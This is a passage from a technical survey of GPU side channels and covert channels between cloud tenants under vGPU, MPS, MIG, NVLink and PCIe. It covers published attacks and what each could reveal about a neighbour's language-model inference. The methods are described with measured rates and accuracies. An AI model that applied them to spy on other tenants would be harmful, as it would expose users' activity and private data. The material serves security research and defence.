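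Graphics programs touch nearly every set in one turn, so the researchers estimated how many of a set's eight entries the neighbour had displaced. They could do this because the reading time rose roughly in proportion to that number. They also cleared the L2 cache before each measurement, because leftover data there made some reads faster regardless of how many entries had been displaced. In one test this reduced the standard deviation of the timings from 2,845 clock cycles to 157. The work needed between turns took about 0.1 milliseconds, which fitted within the shortest turn they recorded, about 1 millisecond.

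They used this to identify which of 100 websites a user was visiting on a virtual desktop. They trained the classifier on recordings from their own virtual machine and tested it on recordings made while the victim's machine loaded the sites. Its average accuracy was 91%, slightly below the 92.3% it achieved on recordings from their own machine. It recognised 44 sites without error but was right only 45% of the time on each of the two worst. Some of its mistakes were between sites from the same company, such as outlook.com and live.com.

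In a second test, they detected whether an opponent in the game Counter-Strike 2 was hiding behind a wall at a particular spot. The game doesn't draw players who are out of sight, and single readings looked the same whether or not a player moved behind the wall. The difference appeared only in statistics gathered over about five seconds. An observer can therefore sometimes detect an effect too weak to show in a single reading, as long as the victim keeps repeating the same activity.

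Neither test involved an AI model, and a language model would use the TLB quite differently. A compute program under vGPU uses 2 MB pages, so each TLB entry covers 32 MB, and a model that fills an 8 GB virtual machine needs only 256 of the 2,048 entries. A conventional model reads all its weights for every token and would touch the same entries each time. An attacker monitoring the TLB could probably learn roughly how much memory the model occupies and when it is working, but little about what a user asked.

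Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because each token uses only the weights of the chosen experts. *MoEcho* (2025) reports an attack on NVIDIA's A6000 that used the chip-wide TLB to recover the order in which experts ran. The observer clears the relevant TLB entries, lets the model run, and then times a memory read that uses each one. A fast read means the model has just used that expert, so this is a reuse channel. Some experts share a block of memory and are hard to tell apart, which produced an error rate of 3.4%. The attack used the performance counters to measure how much work each expert did.

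Jin and colleagues describe their work as the first such attack on the kind of virtualised GPU that public clouds now rent out. Researchers had already carried out attacks between virtual machines, so the claim is limited to this kind of GPU. *Leaky DNN* did so with performance counters. *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*, a workshop paper, also reports that one virtual machine can infer another user's activity through a shared GPU and steal a deep-learning model. Jin and colleagues' attack needs neither counters nor an outdated driver, and its setup copies a machine type that Microsoft Azure offers.

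### Running at the same time under MPS

MPS lets compute programs run at the same time instead of taking turns. When Kim and colleagues repeated their loop test under MPS beside a matrix kernel, the jumps in the timing therefore disappeared. Graphics programs cannot join MPS, so a compute program still takes turns with them. This let Kim and colleagues still identify which of 200 websites a Chrome user was visiting, with an average accuracy of 93.56%. An inference cluster mostly runs compute programs, so MPS largely closes this channel there.

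Sharing an unpartitioned GPU opens side channels because kernels from different tenants can run inside the same compute unit at the same time. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Wenbo Han and Pierre Talbot examined the load/store unit, the part of the compute unit that handles almost every memory instruction. Inference depends heavily on it, since NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication code and FlashAttention, a widely used method for the attention step of language models, both pass their data through the on-chip memory that this unit serves.

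GPU threads run in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together, so a single read instruction can request 32 addresses at once. The on-chip memory has 32 banks, each of which supplies one word at a time. The hardware serves all 32 threads together if they request words from different banks, but requests for different words in the same bank have to queue. Before reading cached data, the hardware also checks which cache lines are present, using four lookup units that each check one line per clock cycle.

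Han and Talbot found that the time for a read from the L1 cache follows a simple formula on the A100 and H100:

time = base + (T − 1) + 2(B − 1).

T is the number of lines handled by the busiest lookup unit, and B is the number of different words requested from the busiest bank. For ordinary four-byte reads the base is 32 cycles. A read takes 32 cycles in the best case, when T and B are both 1, and 32 + 31 + 62 = 125 cycles in the worst case, when both are 32. The same instruction can therefore take almost four times as long just because it requests different addresses.

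This dependence on addresses let Han and Talbot recover the encryption key mentioned above. On an H100 they needed about 1 million timed encryptions through the lookup units and 25 million through the banks. The test took place under clean laboratory conditions. The attacker sent data to an encryption service and received precise timings of the GPU kernel, so the attacker timed the victim directly instead of inferring its activity from their own delays.

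Programs on the same compute unit queue for the same banks and lookup units. When the compute unit is full, reads from a program that launched earlier go ahead of reads from one that launched later, if both use the same quarter of the unit. A program that launches first and always has another read ready can therefore starve its neighbour. A blocked read got through only about once every 32,768 cycles, whereas an unobstructed read from the same on-chip memory takes 24 cycles.

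The table shows how many times slower various kernels from NVIDIA's libraries ran when every compute unit was also running one hostile group of 32 threads. The last row is a test kernel that Han and Talbot wrote for comparison.

| Neighbour's kernel | H100 | A100 | V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small matrix multiplication | 557 | 1,221 | 7.2 |
| Larger matrix multiplication | 563 | 767 | 6.5 |
| Sorting | 229 | 440 | 13.6 |
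| Gathering scattered values | 6.7 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Arithmetic with no memory reads | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The older V100 does not show the long waits, so its slowdowns are much smaller. A single hostile group on one compute unit slowed the small matrix multiplication by a factor of 750 on the newer A100 and 557 on the newer H100. One blocked part delays the whole kernel, because the kernel finishes only when all its parts do.

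Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a language model, so these results should seriously concern anyone who shares a GPU through MPS with strangers. But Han and Talbot tested library kernels, not a running model server. The hostile program also has to launch first, and a victim that uses little on-chip memory bandwidth is barely affected. Giving each tenant separate compute units, as MIG does, prevents the attack.

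Starvation and leakage come from the same queue. The observer waits thousands of cycles if a neighbour's reads keep the unit full, but only a few extra cycles if they occupy it briefly. From that small delay, the observer can tell that the neighbour is reading memory. A spying attacker needs the small delays, since a victim running hundreds of times slower would soon attract attention.

Han and Talbot measured how much data these small delays can carry by building a covert channel between two MPS programs. Contention for the lookup units carried 44.0 megabits per second on an H100, 27.0 on an A100 and 20.0 on a V100, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong. Contention for the banks carried 29.3, 18.0 and 11.4 megabits per second on the same GPUs. The covert channel that Song and colleagues built through host memory carried about 56 bits per second.

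The rates are high partly because the programs used all 132 of the H100's compute units in parallel, so 44.0 megabits per second is only about 0.33 megabits per second for each unit. The rates also rely on a sender that deliberately creates the worst possible contention at agreed times. Han and Talbot did not try to use this method to infer anything about an unwitting neighbour's AI model.

### Contention for the shared L2 cache

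Programs can displace each other's data in the L2 cache under both MPS and time slicing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) found in *Invalidate+Compare* that NVIDIA GPUs automatically empty all L1 caches whenever they switch between programs. Under time slicing, an observer therefore can't learn anything about a victim from L1 and has to look at L2.

In their review of earlier attacks, Kim and colleagues describe two ways to watch the L2 cache. An observer can monitor particular cache sets and note which ones lose data, or fill as much of the cache as possible and see how much of that data survives. The second method gives only a single measure of how heavily the neighbour is using memory, but it doesn't require the observer to know which addresses map to which sets.

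Both approaches usually rely on timing, which is less dependable on GPUs than on CPUs because a GPU changes its clock speed with its workload, and its cycle counter changes speed with it. Zhang and colleagues measured this on an RTX 3080, whose clock ranges from 210 to 2,100 MHz. Reading data from L2 at the highest speed took about 530 cycles, roughly the same as fetching data that was missing from L2 at around 550 MHz. An observer who counted cycles could easily confuse the two.

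They avoided timing altogether by using a cache-maintenance instruction that NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere GPUs. The instruction deletes a piece of data from the L2 cache without first saving it to the GPU's main memory. For example, main memory might hold a 0 when the observer writes a 1, which at first exists only in the cache. If the victim needs that cache space when it runs next, the hardware moves the 1 to main memory.

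Afterwards the observer discards whatever is left in the cache and reads the value back from main memory. The value is 1 if the victim displaced the data and 0 if it did not. Because the observer reads a stored value instead of timing an access, changes in clock speed do not affect the result.

Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the victim contended for each cache set. As with the TLB, recording only whether the victim had used a set revealed little, because common GPU workloads touch nearly all the sets in every turn. They used the contention measurements to identify web pages that a user visited, and the method stayed accurate over time. They also recovered keystrokes from the operating system's on-screen keyboard, which could expose a login password.

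A tenant can use the L2 cache to slow a neighbour as well as to watch one. Han and Talbot describe a 2025 attack by Qizhong Wang and colleagues in which a kernel fills part of every L2 set with useless data and marks it as the last to be removed. This leaves the victim less cache space, so it has to fetch more data from main memory.

Language models are a difficult target for cache observation because of their size. Each decode step reads nearly all of a model's parameters. For a model with 7 billion two-byte parameters, that is 14 GB, about 280 times the capacity of the H100's L2 cache. An observer would easily notice that the model was running, but telling one prompt from another would be much harder because every step displaces nearly everything in the cache, whatever the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' targets, web pages and a virtual keyboard, produce much lighter and more varied activity.

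## Leakage across hardware partitions

The programs in the previous section could observe each other because they shared caches, TLBs or compute units, or took turns on the same chip. MIG is meant to prevent this sharing by giving each tenant a fixed part of the GPU. Researchers have therefore looked for leaks between MIG instances mainly in the parts of the system that NVIDIA did not divide, and have found several since 2023.

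### What MIG separates

NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020 with its Ampere data-centre GPUs, such as the A100 and A30, and revised it in 2022 for its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. According to NVIDIA's documentation, each instance has separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system, including the ports of the crossbar (the on-chip network between the compute units and the L2 cache), the L2 cache, the memory controllers and the buses to the GPU's main memory.

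NVIDIA promises to isolate the whole memory system between partitions, but its list of isolated components leaves some parts out. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) examined TLBs because NVIDIA had not mentioned them. Wang and Oswald later checked whether other parts were isolated, including the command processor, which receives kernel launches from the CPU.

NVIDIA makes a stronger security claim for the Hopper version. It designed this version to support confidential computing, which protects a tenant's data even from the cloud operator, and its white paper on that system lists cache side channels as mitigated, according to Gu and colleagues.

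In the MIG studies below, the observer and the victim are unprivileged users, and each can launch kernels only in their own instance.

### The last-level TLB on Ampere

NVIDIA doesn't publish the design of its TLBs, and timing alone gives little information about them. On an A30, a read takes a similar time whether its address translation is in the first, second or third level of TLB. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed a translation in the page table, the full list of translations that the GPU keeps in its main memory, while an old copy remained in the TLB. They then tried to displace the old copy before reading the address again. If the GPU used the new translation, the old copy had been displaced.

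They applied this test to A30 and A100 GPUs, first undivided and then with MIG turned on. MIG assigns each large group of compute units to one instance, so instances do not share the first two TLB levels. But the chip-wide third level appeared exactly as large from inside a MIG instance as on the undivided GPU, and further tests confirmed that one instance could evict another's entries.

A read whose address translation was missing from all three levels took more than 1,250 clock cycles, compared with fewer than 850 when the translation was present. Zhang and colleagues used this gap to build a covert channel between two instances of an A30. It carried about 31 kilobits per second with 0.2% of bits wrong. They repeated the test on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service, with three of their own accounts on one A100. The rate was the same even while the third account trained a neural network. It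 fell to about 25 kilobits per second only when the sender's own instance was also training.

The third account made no difference because ordinary programs hardly ever use the last-level TLB. The second level has 2,048 entries, and each can hold translations for 16 pages of 2 MB, so together they cover

2,048 × 16 × 2 MB = 64 GB.

No MIG instance on these GPUs has more than 40 GB of memory, so once a program has been running for a while, the second-level TLB holds nearly all the address translations it needs. The last-level TLB then gets few requests, which is good for a covert channel but means an observer can learn almost nothing about a running model.

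The exception is the start-up phase, when a program touches its memory for the first time. Zhang and colleagues recorded which parts of the last-level TLB a neighbour used during the first 30 seconds of training a neural network in each of six machine-learning frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. A classifier identified the framework in every test, even when the neighbour trained a different network or used different data, because each framework loads models and data into memory in its own way.

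The experiment identified the framework, not the model, so Gu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a way to fingerprint a victim's model. Many customers run a framework from an image their cloud provider supplies, so knowing the framework may reveal which image a tenant uses, but not what the tenant does with it.

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA says it has mitigated the TLB channel on Hopper GPUs. Ampere GPUs probably still have the flaw, since Zhang and colleagues write that dividing the last-level TLB would require a hardware change.

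### Memory barriers on Hopper

GPU threads run in parallel, and the hardware may complete their reads and writes in a different order from the one in the program. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a thread's earlier reads and writes finish before its later ones begin. A barrier can apply to a small block of threads, to the whole GPU, or to the whole system including the CPU.

Gu and colleagues found experimentally that some memory barriers cross MIG's boundaries. In one instance of an H100, they ran a kernel that did nothing but count, which should make very few requests to the L2 cache, and measured its requests with NVIDIA's profiler. In a second instance, they ran another program and varied what it did. The number of requests did not change when that program read and wrote data, but it rose from about 2,000 to about 43,000 when the program launched one kernel after another.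 Almost all of the extra requests were memory barriers, which the counting kernel had not issued.

To find the cause, Gu and colleagues had the second program issue barriers directly. Barriers for a block of threads had no effect on the other instance, but barriers for the whole GPU or the whole system raised the tally. They concluded that NVIDIA's driver issues these wide barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, and that the barriers take effect in every instance's share of the L2 cache.

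The design of the cache may explain this. According to NVIDIA, the L2 on its large data-centre GPUs since Ampere consists of separate caches, with a connection that keeps them consistent. A barrier for the whole GPU may have to reach all of them, whichever tenant caused it. Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

An ordinary tenant usually can't run the profiler, so the researchers looked for an effect on speed. While the neighbour launched kernels, a large number of parallel reads from the L2 cache took 0.6% longer on average, but single measurements varied too much to be useful. A stricter type of read, which NVIDIA seems to provide for cases where order matters, slowed by 0.7% and gave much steadier measurements. These reads took nearly 1,600 clock cycles, so the delay was about 11 cycles, which was enough to distinguish measurements taken with and without the neighbour's activity.

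The leak therefore works in this order:

1. The victim's program launches a kernel, for example to multiply two matrices.
2. The driver issues barriers that apply to the whole GPU.
3. The barriers reach the observer's part of the L2 cache.
4. The observer's strict reads take slightly longer until the barriers have passed.

The number of barriers changed with the frequency of kernel launches but not with the number of threads in the kernel. An observer can therefore record the timing of a neighbour's kernel launches but not what the kernels compute.

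Language models produce a lot of this signal. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small text generator, launched about 19,000 kernels but copied memory only 905 times. Models also differ in the order and length of their kernels, so each has its own timing pattern.

Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces for each of 20 models while varying the prompts. Their classifier reached an average F1 score of 94.28%. It did slightly better on models that only generate text (94.58%) than on those that encode an input before producing an output, such as translation models (93.71%). The observer had profiled all 20 models on the same GPU, and the models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters.

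For GPT-Neo 1.3B, they also estimated output length from decode time. Outputs of 30 to 32 tokens took about 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, so each extra token added nearly 60 milliseconds, which is long compared with the observer's measurements. For outputs of 30 to 100 tokens, they identified the exact length in 97.4% of cases. This result depends on a batch size of one.

Prompt length was harder to determine because a slightly longer prompt adds little time to prefill. Gu and colleagues could distinguish prompts that differed by about 15 tokens, roughly 11 words, with over 90% accuracy. With Llama-3.2 1B, prefill was so short that they considered input length very difficult to infer.

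In some models, the input also affects which kernels run, so the rhythm can reveal something about the input's content. Gu and colleagues tested an object-detection model, which does more work when an image contains more objects. Using 50 traffic-camera images, their classifier separated light from heavy traffic with an F1 score of 83%. They also chose 20 prompts of equal length that a mixture-of-experts model routed differently, and their classifier recognised them with a score of 99%. Fu and colleagues used a similar effect to infer an agent's instructions. The mixture-of-experts test shows that an observer can recognise a prompt from a known list selected for differences in routing, which is much easier than recovering an unknown prompt.

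Every tenant's barriers also look the same, so if a third tenant is launching kernels, the observer can't tell whose launch caused a delay. Gu and colleagues measured this effect with a covert channel, whose capacity fell from 1.57 kilobits per second on an otherwise idle GPU to 0.77 when two other programs were each launching 3,000 kernels per second. They did not repeat the model-identification test with additional tenants, so the 94.28% applies to a GPU with only two active tenants.

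The side channel also worked on the H200, another Hopper GPU, but failed on the Ampere A30 and A100. Barriers cross between instances on Ampere too, so a cooperating sender can still signal by issuing them deliberately. But launching a kernel on Ampere doesn't produce a barrier that reaches other instances. Only creating or ending a program's session on the GPU, or certain memory operations such as copying, does. A model that fits in its instance's memory rarely does these things while it runs. Gu and colleagues note that a victim who constantly copies data, for example because the model is too large for the instance, might still be exposed.

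### Page migration on Grace Hopper

NVIDIA's Grace Hopper module combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU, which can read the CPU's memory directly over the fast NVLink connection. This helps programs that need more memory than the GPU has, such as those storing a very large KV cache. The GPU still reads its own memory faster, so the system automatically moves heavily used data there. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found two leaks in this process, one in the hardware and one in the driver.

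The GPU counts how often it reads from each region of CPU memory. When a count reaches a threshold, 256 by default, the GPU sends an interrupt to the CPU. NVIDIA's driver then moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read most recently. A program can tell when one of its pages has moved because its reads from that page become faster.

The GPU has 256 counters, arranged in eight sets of 32, and each counter covers 2 MB of memory. If programs read from too many regions, the hardware reassigns a counter and loses the old count. Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested whether a program in one MIG instance could make a program in another lose its count. The first program read a page repeatedly, stopping just short of the threshold for moving it. The second program then read many other pages. When the first program resumed, its page usually failed to move if the second program had read more than about 360 to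 380 pages. The result was the same when both programs ran on an undivided GPU, so MIG does not divide the counters.

An observer can therefore tell that a neighbour is reading CPU memory when the observer's own page doesn't move as it should. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used this to identify which of ten test kernels a neighbour was running, but they had modified those kernels to keep their data in CPU memory. A model that fits entirely in GPU memory would hardly use the counters.

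The second leak affects more kinds of work because it comes from the driver. Tenants on Grace Hopper use their MIG instances from containers, which are isolated software environments that share one operating system and one copy of NVIDIA's driver. The driver moves pages in the same work queue in which it handles page faults, which occur when the GPU needs data that is not currently available to it. A page move may also have to wait while another operation allocates or frees memory. If a neighbour is keeping the driver busy, the observer's page takes longer to move.

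Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured the wait by counting how many reads the observer could make before the page moved, usually 20 to 30 on an idle system. They trained classifiers on records of how the wait changed over time.

| Leak | Neighbour's activity | Number of candidates | Best average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counters | Modified test kernels | 10 | 94.5% |
| Shared driver | NVIDIA's sample GPU programs | 25 | 93.6% |
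| Shared driver | Language models | 20 | 93.7% |
| Shared driver | CPU benchmark programs | 25 | 89.0% |

In the last test, the neighbour didn't use the GPU at all. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the signal to an operating system lock that protects a program's list of memory regions. The driver needs this lock before it can move a page. This doesn't fully explain the result, because each program has its own list and the observer and victim were different programs. The leak may have another cause, such as general load on the operating system.

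The 20 language models were the same ones that Gu and colleagues had tested, and the best scores are nearly identical. Memory barriers reveal a model while it is working, whereas the driver delays come largely from a program starting up, loading the model and shutting down.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimated how many tokens Gemma 3 1B had processed, counting the prompt and response together, with a mean error of 4.6 tokens. The prompts had 8 to 18 tokens and the responses 9 to 128. They looked for the pattern of delays that appears when a program shuts down and took a later shutdown to mean a longer response, so the method needs the program to end after a single request. They used only 20 prompts, and the same prompts probably appeared in both the training and test data.

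An inference server normally keeps running between requests, so this pattern would not appear after each response. The method would be more relevant to a service that starts a new process for every request. On a long-running server, an observer would be more likely to learn which model the operator had just loaded.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also tested how well model identification transfers to another machine. They trained a classifier on a Grace Hopper system at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on one with a different driver version, rented from the cloud company Lambda. It identified the right model in 72% of cases, compared with 5% for random guessing. The drop from about 94% is partly due to a different classifier and a different set of measurements, all of which described model loading. But it suggests that accuracy measured on a single machine overstates what an observer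 could achieve elsewhere.

The counters might leak more detail than these tests show. Two tenants' pages can lie in the same 2 MB region and therefore share a counter. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that an observer could raise the count, let the victim run, and then see how many more reads are needed to reach the threshold. They put the error in the estimate of the victim's reads at about 5%, but did not use this method to infer anything about an AI model.

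### Video engines, memory frequency and page faults

GPUs also contain specialised engines for encoding and decoding video and for processing JPEG images. Miao, Zhang and colleagues studied these engines in *Veiled Pathways* (2024) because earlier work had mostly covered the compute units and their caches. NVIDIA's monitoring software shows any user how busy each engine is, so an observer doesn't have to time a probe.

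Under MPS, all programs on a GPU share the same engines. Miao and colleagues recorded the activity of the video decoder while a user visited 40 websites that play videos automatically. Because the videos differed in resolution, frame rate and format, a classifier could identify the website with 89.17% accuracy. Adding a record of GPU memory use raised accuracy to 98.33%.

The JPEG engine is closer to AI workloads because it decodes each batch of images when a program trains an image-recognition network. It is then idle while the GPU computes, so a more complex network, which needs more time for each batch, keeps the engine less busy. Miao and colleagues could see this difference between four networks of increasing depth. They also found that total use of the engine rose in proportion to the number of images. An observer on a GPU shared through MPS could therefore probably estimate how many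 images an image-analysis service was handling, if the service used this engine.

Another channel uses the clock speed of the GPU's main memory, which rises from 405 MHz to 9,251 MHz on an RTX 3080 when any program launches a kernel, even an empty one. As a covert channel, this carried only 0.5 bits per second. Dividing the memory between programs doesn't close the channel, because one clock controls all of the memory.

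Miao and colleagues demonstrated these channels only under MPS. They write that MIG gives each instance its own video and image engines, which should close the channels that rely on those engines. They tested the memory clock on a desktop GPU that has no MIG mode. The only leak they showed between MIG instances came from contention for the PCIe link.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that *MIGraine* (2026), by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, demonstrates another leak between MIG instances, through contention over page faults, even when each instance belongs to a separate vGPU machine. Using vGPU to give every tenant a separate copy of the driver seems an obvious way to close the driver leak on Grace Hopper, but NVIDIA doesn't yet offer vGPU on Arm CPUs such as Grace's. Nazaraliyev and colleagues had already cautioned that the delays might move to the host software that coordinates the separate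 drivers. The *MIGraine* result supports that concern, although it involves a different kind of event.

### What MIG removes and what it leaves shared

MIG blocks most of the channels that exist between programs sharing an undivided GPU. Instances run at the same time on separate compute units, so an observer can't measure the length of a neighbour's turn or make a neighbour's reads queue behind the observer's. One instance also can't normally push another's data out of the L2 cache. Gu and colleagues tested reads, writes, kernel launches and memory operations, and none of them displaced another instance's data.

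The one exception was that when a program in any instance ended its session on the GPU, the hardware emptied the entire L2 cache, including other tenants' parts. Gu and colleagues consider this hard to exploit because most programs end their sessions only when they exit.

| Resource | State under MIG |
|---|---|
| Compute units and L1 caches | Separate |
| L2 cache contents | Separate, except when a program ends its session |
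| Crossbar ports, memory controllers and memory buses | Separate |
| Video and JPEG engines | Separate |
| Last-level TLB | Shared on Ampere; NVIDIA reports the channel mitigated on Hopper |
| Memory barriers | Cross between instances on Ampere and Hopper, but kernel launches cause them only on Hopper |
| Page-migration counters | Shared on Grace Hopper |
| NVIDIA's driver | Shared when tenants use containers on one operating system |
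| PCIe link and power budget | Shared |

NVIDIA divided the parts that store data, move it within the GPU or compute with it, where contention noticeably slows tenants' work. Most of the leaks come from parts that coordinate the whole chip or server by translating addresses, keeping memory operations in order, counting reads and handling interrupts. The PCIe link is an exception because it carries large amounts of data, and contention for it can slow a neighbour considerably.

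A resource's capacity as a covert channel is a poor guide to how much it reveals about an unsuspecting victim. The shared TLB carried about 31 kilobits per second, roughly 20 times the capacity of the memory-barrier channel, but it revealed only which framework a neighbour was starting. Memory barriers revealed the exact number of tokens in a response. The two resources differ in how often a normal program uses them. A running model hardly touches the last-level TLB, but it launches thousands of kernels for a single response.

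Performance tests are also unlikely to find such leaks. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a neighbour that launched kernels continuously slowed the observer's reads by less than 1%. An operator who checked MIG only for noisy neighbours would reasonably conclude that the instances were well isolated.

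## Leakage through links and host memory

A tenant who rents a whole GPU doesn't share the chip, but their data still travels over links and through host memory that other tenants may use. Researchers have measured contention on the NVLink connections between GPUs, on the PCIe connection between a GPU and the CPU, and at the memory controller, the part of the CPU that handles reads and writes to host memory.

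### Links between GPUs

NVLink lets a program on one GPU read data directly from another GPU's memory. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs, to test which GPU's cache stores that data. Read times fell into four groups, from just over 250 clock cycles for cached data on the same GPU to more than 850 for uncached data on another. They concluded that each L2 cache holds data from its own GPU's main memory, whichever GPU reads it.

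A program on GPU B can therefore place data in GPU A's memory and read it over NVLink, which fills part of A's L2 cache. This lets an observer run Prime+Probe, the method Jin and colleagues used on the TLB, from a different GPU. The observer keeps its timing records in B's memory, so saving them does not disturb the cache it is watching. Defences that divide a GPU among the programs running on it don't help, because the observer's program runs on another GPU.

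As a covert channel, this carried 3.95 MB per second (about 32 megabits) with 1.3% of bits wrong. Dutta and colleagues also recorded which of 256 cache sets a victim used over time. From these recordings, a classifier correctly identified which of six NVIDIA sample programs was running in 99.91% of 7,200 tests. This was a fairly easy test because the programs differed widely; they included a histogram and a matrix multiplication.

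They then watched a small neural network during training. The average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons in its one hidden layer to 10,197 with 512. They could also see in the recording that the network made two passes through its training data. They describe the result as preliminary, and no other programs were running on the machine.

The observer needs permission to allocate memory on the victim's GPU. Users of a shared research server may well have it, but a cloud customer who can reach only one GPU should not have it. Leakage through the remote L2 cache is therefore mainly a risk on multi-GPU servers where several users can run programs on any of the GPUs.

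In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) found two leaks in NVLink, one through timing and the other through NVIDIA's performance counters for the link.

To measure the timing leak, the observer repeatedly copies a small amount of data between two GPUs while the victim moves data over the same link. The two transfers compete for the link and for the hardware that connects it to each GPU. A competing transfer of 4 bytes delayed the observer's copy by more than 10%, because NVLink always sends at least 32 bytes. Like the cache attack, this attack requires access to both GPUs.

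In the counter leak, the observer reads counters that total all traffic on a link, including other users'. The counters also show the direction of the traffic and, in one mode, separate figures for each physical link. Administrators can restrict these counters, but a tenant who controls their own virtual machine may be able to get around this with an older driver, as in *Leaky DNN*.

Zhang and colleagues measured both leaks as covert channels on the DGX-1 and on a Google Cloud machine with V100 GPUs. Contention carried 70.59 kilobits per second on the V100s with an error rate of 4.78%, and 60.71 on the P100s with an error rate of 1.86%. The capacity formula from earlier in the report gives about 51 kilobits per second for the V100s and 53 for the P100s, so the slower P100 channel is at least as good after accounting for errors. These estimates are rough because the measured error rate also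 includes missing and extra bits, which the formula does not cover. The counters carried at most 1.88 kilobits per second, since reading them takes much longer than timing a copy.

They also tried to identify which of 18 programs a victim was running. Eight were molecular simulations and ten were neural networks in training. The table gives the best F1 score of three classifiers.

| GPUs used by the victim | P100, timing only | P100, timing and counters | V100, timing only | V100, timing and counters |
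|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.69% | 92.22% | 96.77% | 97.78% |
| 4 | 88.04% | 95.43% | 89.17% | 88.60% |
| 8 | 82.27% | 90.91% | 73.41% | 85.40% |

Timing alone worked well in most cases, so restricting the counters would weaken the attack but not stop it. On the V100s, accuracy fell as the victim used more GPUs, possibly because the observer watched only one of the many links involved.

The counters also leaked information between virtual machines. Zhang and colleagues rented a machine with four V100s from Google and created two virtual machines on it, each with two GPUs. In one, a victim program rendered 3D characters and exchanged data between its two GPUs. In the other, an observer read the counters on a GPU that had an unused link to one of the victim's GPUs. The readings changed with the victim's activity, although none of its traffic should have crossed that link. A classifier identified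 which of 50 characters the victim was rendering with an F1 score of 88.57%. The researchers don't explain how the traffic affected the counters. They also set up both virtual machines themselves, so the test doesn't show that Google places different customers on linked GPUs.

All these results come from the P100 and V100, which predate the A100 of 2020. A P100 has four NVLink connections of 20 GB per second in each direction, a V100 has six of 25, and an A100 has twelve of 25. Zhang and colleagues found less contention when three links joined a pair of GPUs than when one did, so the timing signal may be weaker on newer GPUs. They left the A100 and NVSwitch, the chip that connects larger groups of GPUs, for future work.

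Neither team tested a language model. A model split across several GPUs exchanges data between them for every token, so its NVLink traffic would probably show when it was generating and for how long. An operator can prevent other tenants from measuring contention on a set of links by giving one tenant all the GPUs connected to them.

### The PCIe connection

*LockedDown*, by Side, Yao and Zhang, studies contention between programs that share a GPU and therefore its PCIe link. The observing program times its own copies to the GPU, which slow down when another program is also moving data.

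The effect is hard to measure unless the observer nearly fills the link. When the observer copied ordinary memory, NVIDIA's software first had to move the data to a temporary buffer, so the copies used only about 30% of the link's bandwidth, too little for stable readings. The researchers avoided this extra step by using pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place. This raised the load to more than 77%, enough to stabilise the readings.

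Side and colleagues used this contention to send up to 90 kilobits per second between two vGPU virtual machines. Such machines can normally observe only what a neighbour leaves behind, because they take turns on the compute units. The copy engines are not subject to those turns, however, so two machines can move data at the same time.

They also identified websites from the PCIe traffic a browser generates when it uses the GPU to draw a page. Accuracy reached 95.2% for ordinary browsers and 90.6% for Tor, a browser designed to hide which sites a person visits.

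Giving each tenant a whole GPU prevents this attack, because each GPU has its own connection to the server. But a CPU supports a limited number of PCIe connections, so server makers often add a PCIe switch, which lets several devices share a connection. In *Invisible Probe*, Tan, Wan and colleagues measured contention inside such a switch in a server where the victim had a GPU to itself.

The observer worked from a second machine and never ran anything on the server. The server allowed them to read a small piece of its memory using RDMA (remote direct memory access), a method common in data centres that lets one machine read another's memory through the network card without involving the other machine's CPU. The network card fetched the data for each request through the same PCIe switch that the victim's GPU used, so requests had to wait when the GPU was moving data.

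Requests were about 1.3 microseconds apart when the link was quiet and 9.6 microseconds apart when the CPU was copying a large array to the GPU and back. This 8.3-microsecond difference is large for a side channel. Tan and colleagues compare it with an earlier RDMA attack on a server's CPU cache, which relied on differences of about 100 nanoseconds.

They detected 98.97% of a remote user's keystrokes and identified which of 100 web pages the user visited with 96.31% accuracy. They also used the method to tell apart ten neural networks during training. Networks produce different patterns on the link because the training software sends data to the GPU at different points for different layer types. In a separate test on Alibaba Cloud, they timed requests to a fast solid-state drive to detect traffic on a network card, and identified web pages with 91.02% accuracy.

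Side and colleagues object that this arrangement is uncommon because GPUs nearly always have their own PCIe lanes to the CPU. Their examples are mostly desktop processors and motherboards with one or two GPUs. Tan and colleagues point to a server sold for deep learning with eight GPUs, four solid-state drives and a fast network card, whose CPUs offer only three full-width connections each. The objection is probably right for workstations but weaker for the dense servers that inference operators use.

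The RDMA probe is also relevant to clusters that run prefill and decode on different servers, because the KV cache then has to cross the network. An 8,000-token prompt can produce about 1 GB of KV cache, as calculated earlier. At 16 GB per second, the speed of the PCIe connection in these experiments, the transfer would take at least 63 milliseconds. An observer taking a reading every 10 microseconds would get thousands of readings during the transfer and could perhaps estimate the prompt's length. Tan and colleagues did not test this. They also connected their two machines with a direct cable, so they did not measure how much noise other tenants' traffic would add on a busy network.

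### Why a model in GPU memory is hard to detect

Most language models in production keep all their weights and their KV cache in GPU memory, so they move very little data to or from the host while they generate text.

The server sends a prompt to the GPU as a list of numbers. At four bytes per token, an 8,000-token prompt takes up 32 KB, which a 16 GB-per-second link can move in about 2 microseconds. Each output token adds a few bytes in the other direction, and the commands the CPU sends to launch kernels are also small. Loading the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model takes nearly a second on the same link, but the server does this only once, when the model starts.

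An observer on the PCIe link could therefore probably tell when an operator loaded a model and roughly how large it was. Detecting individual requests would be much harder. The strong results above come from web pages, 3D graphics and training, which move data between devices repeatedly.

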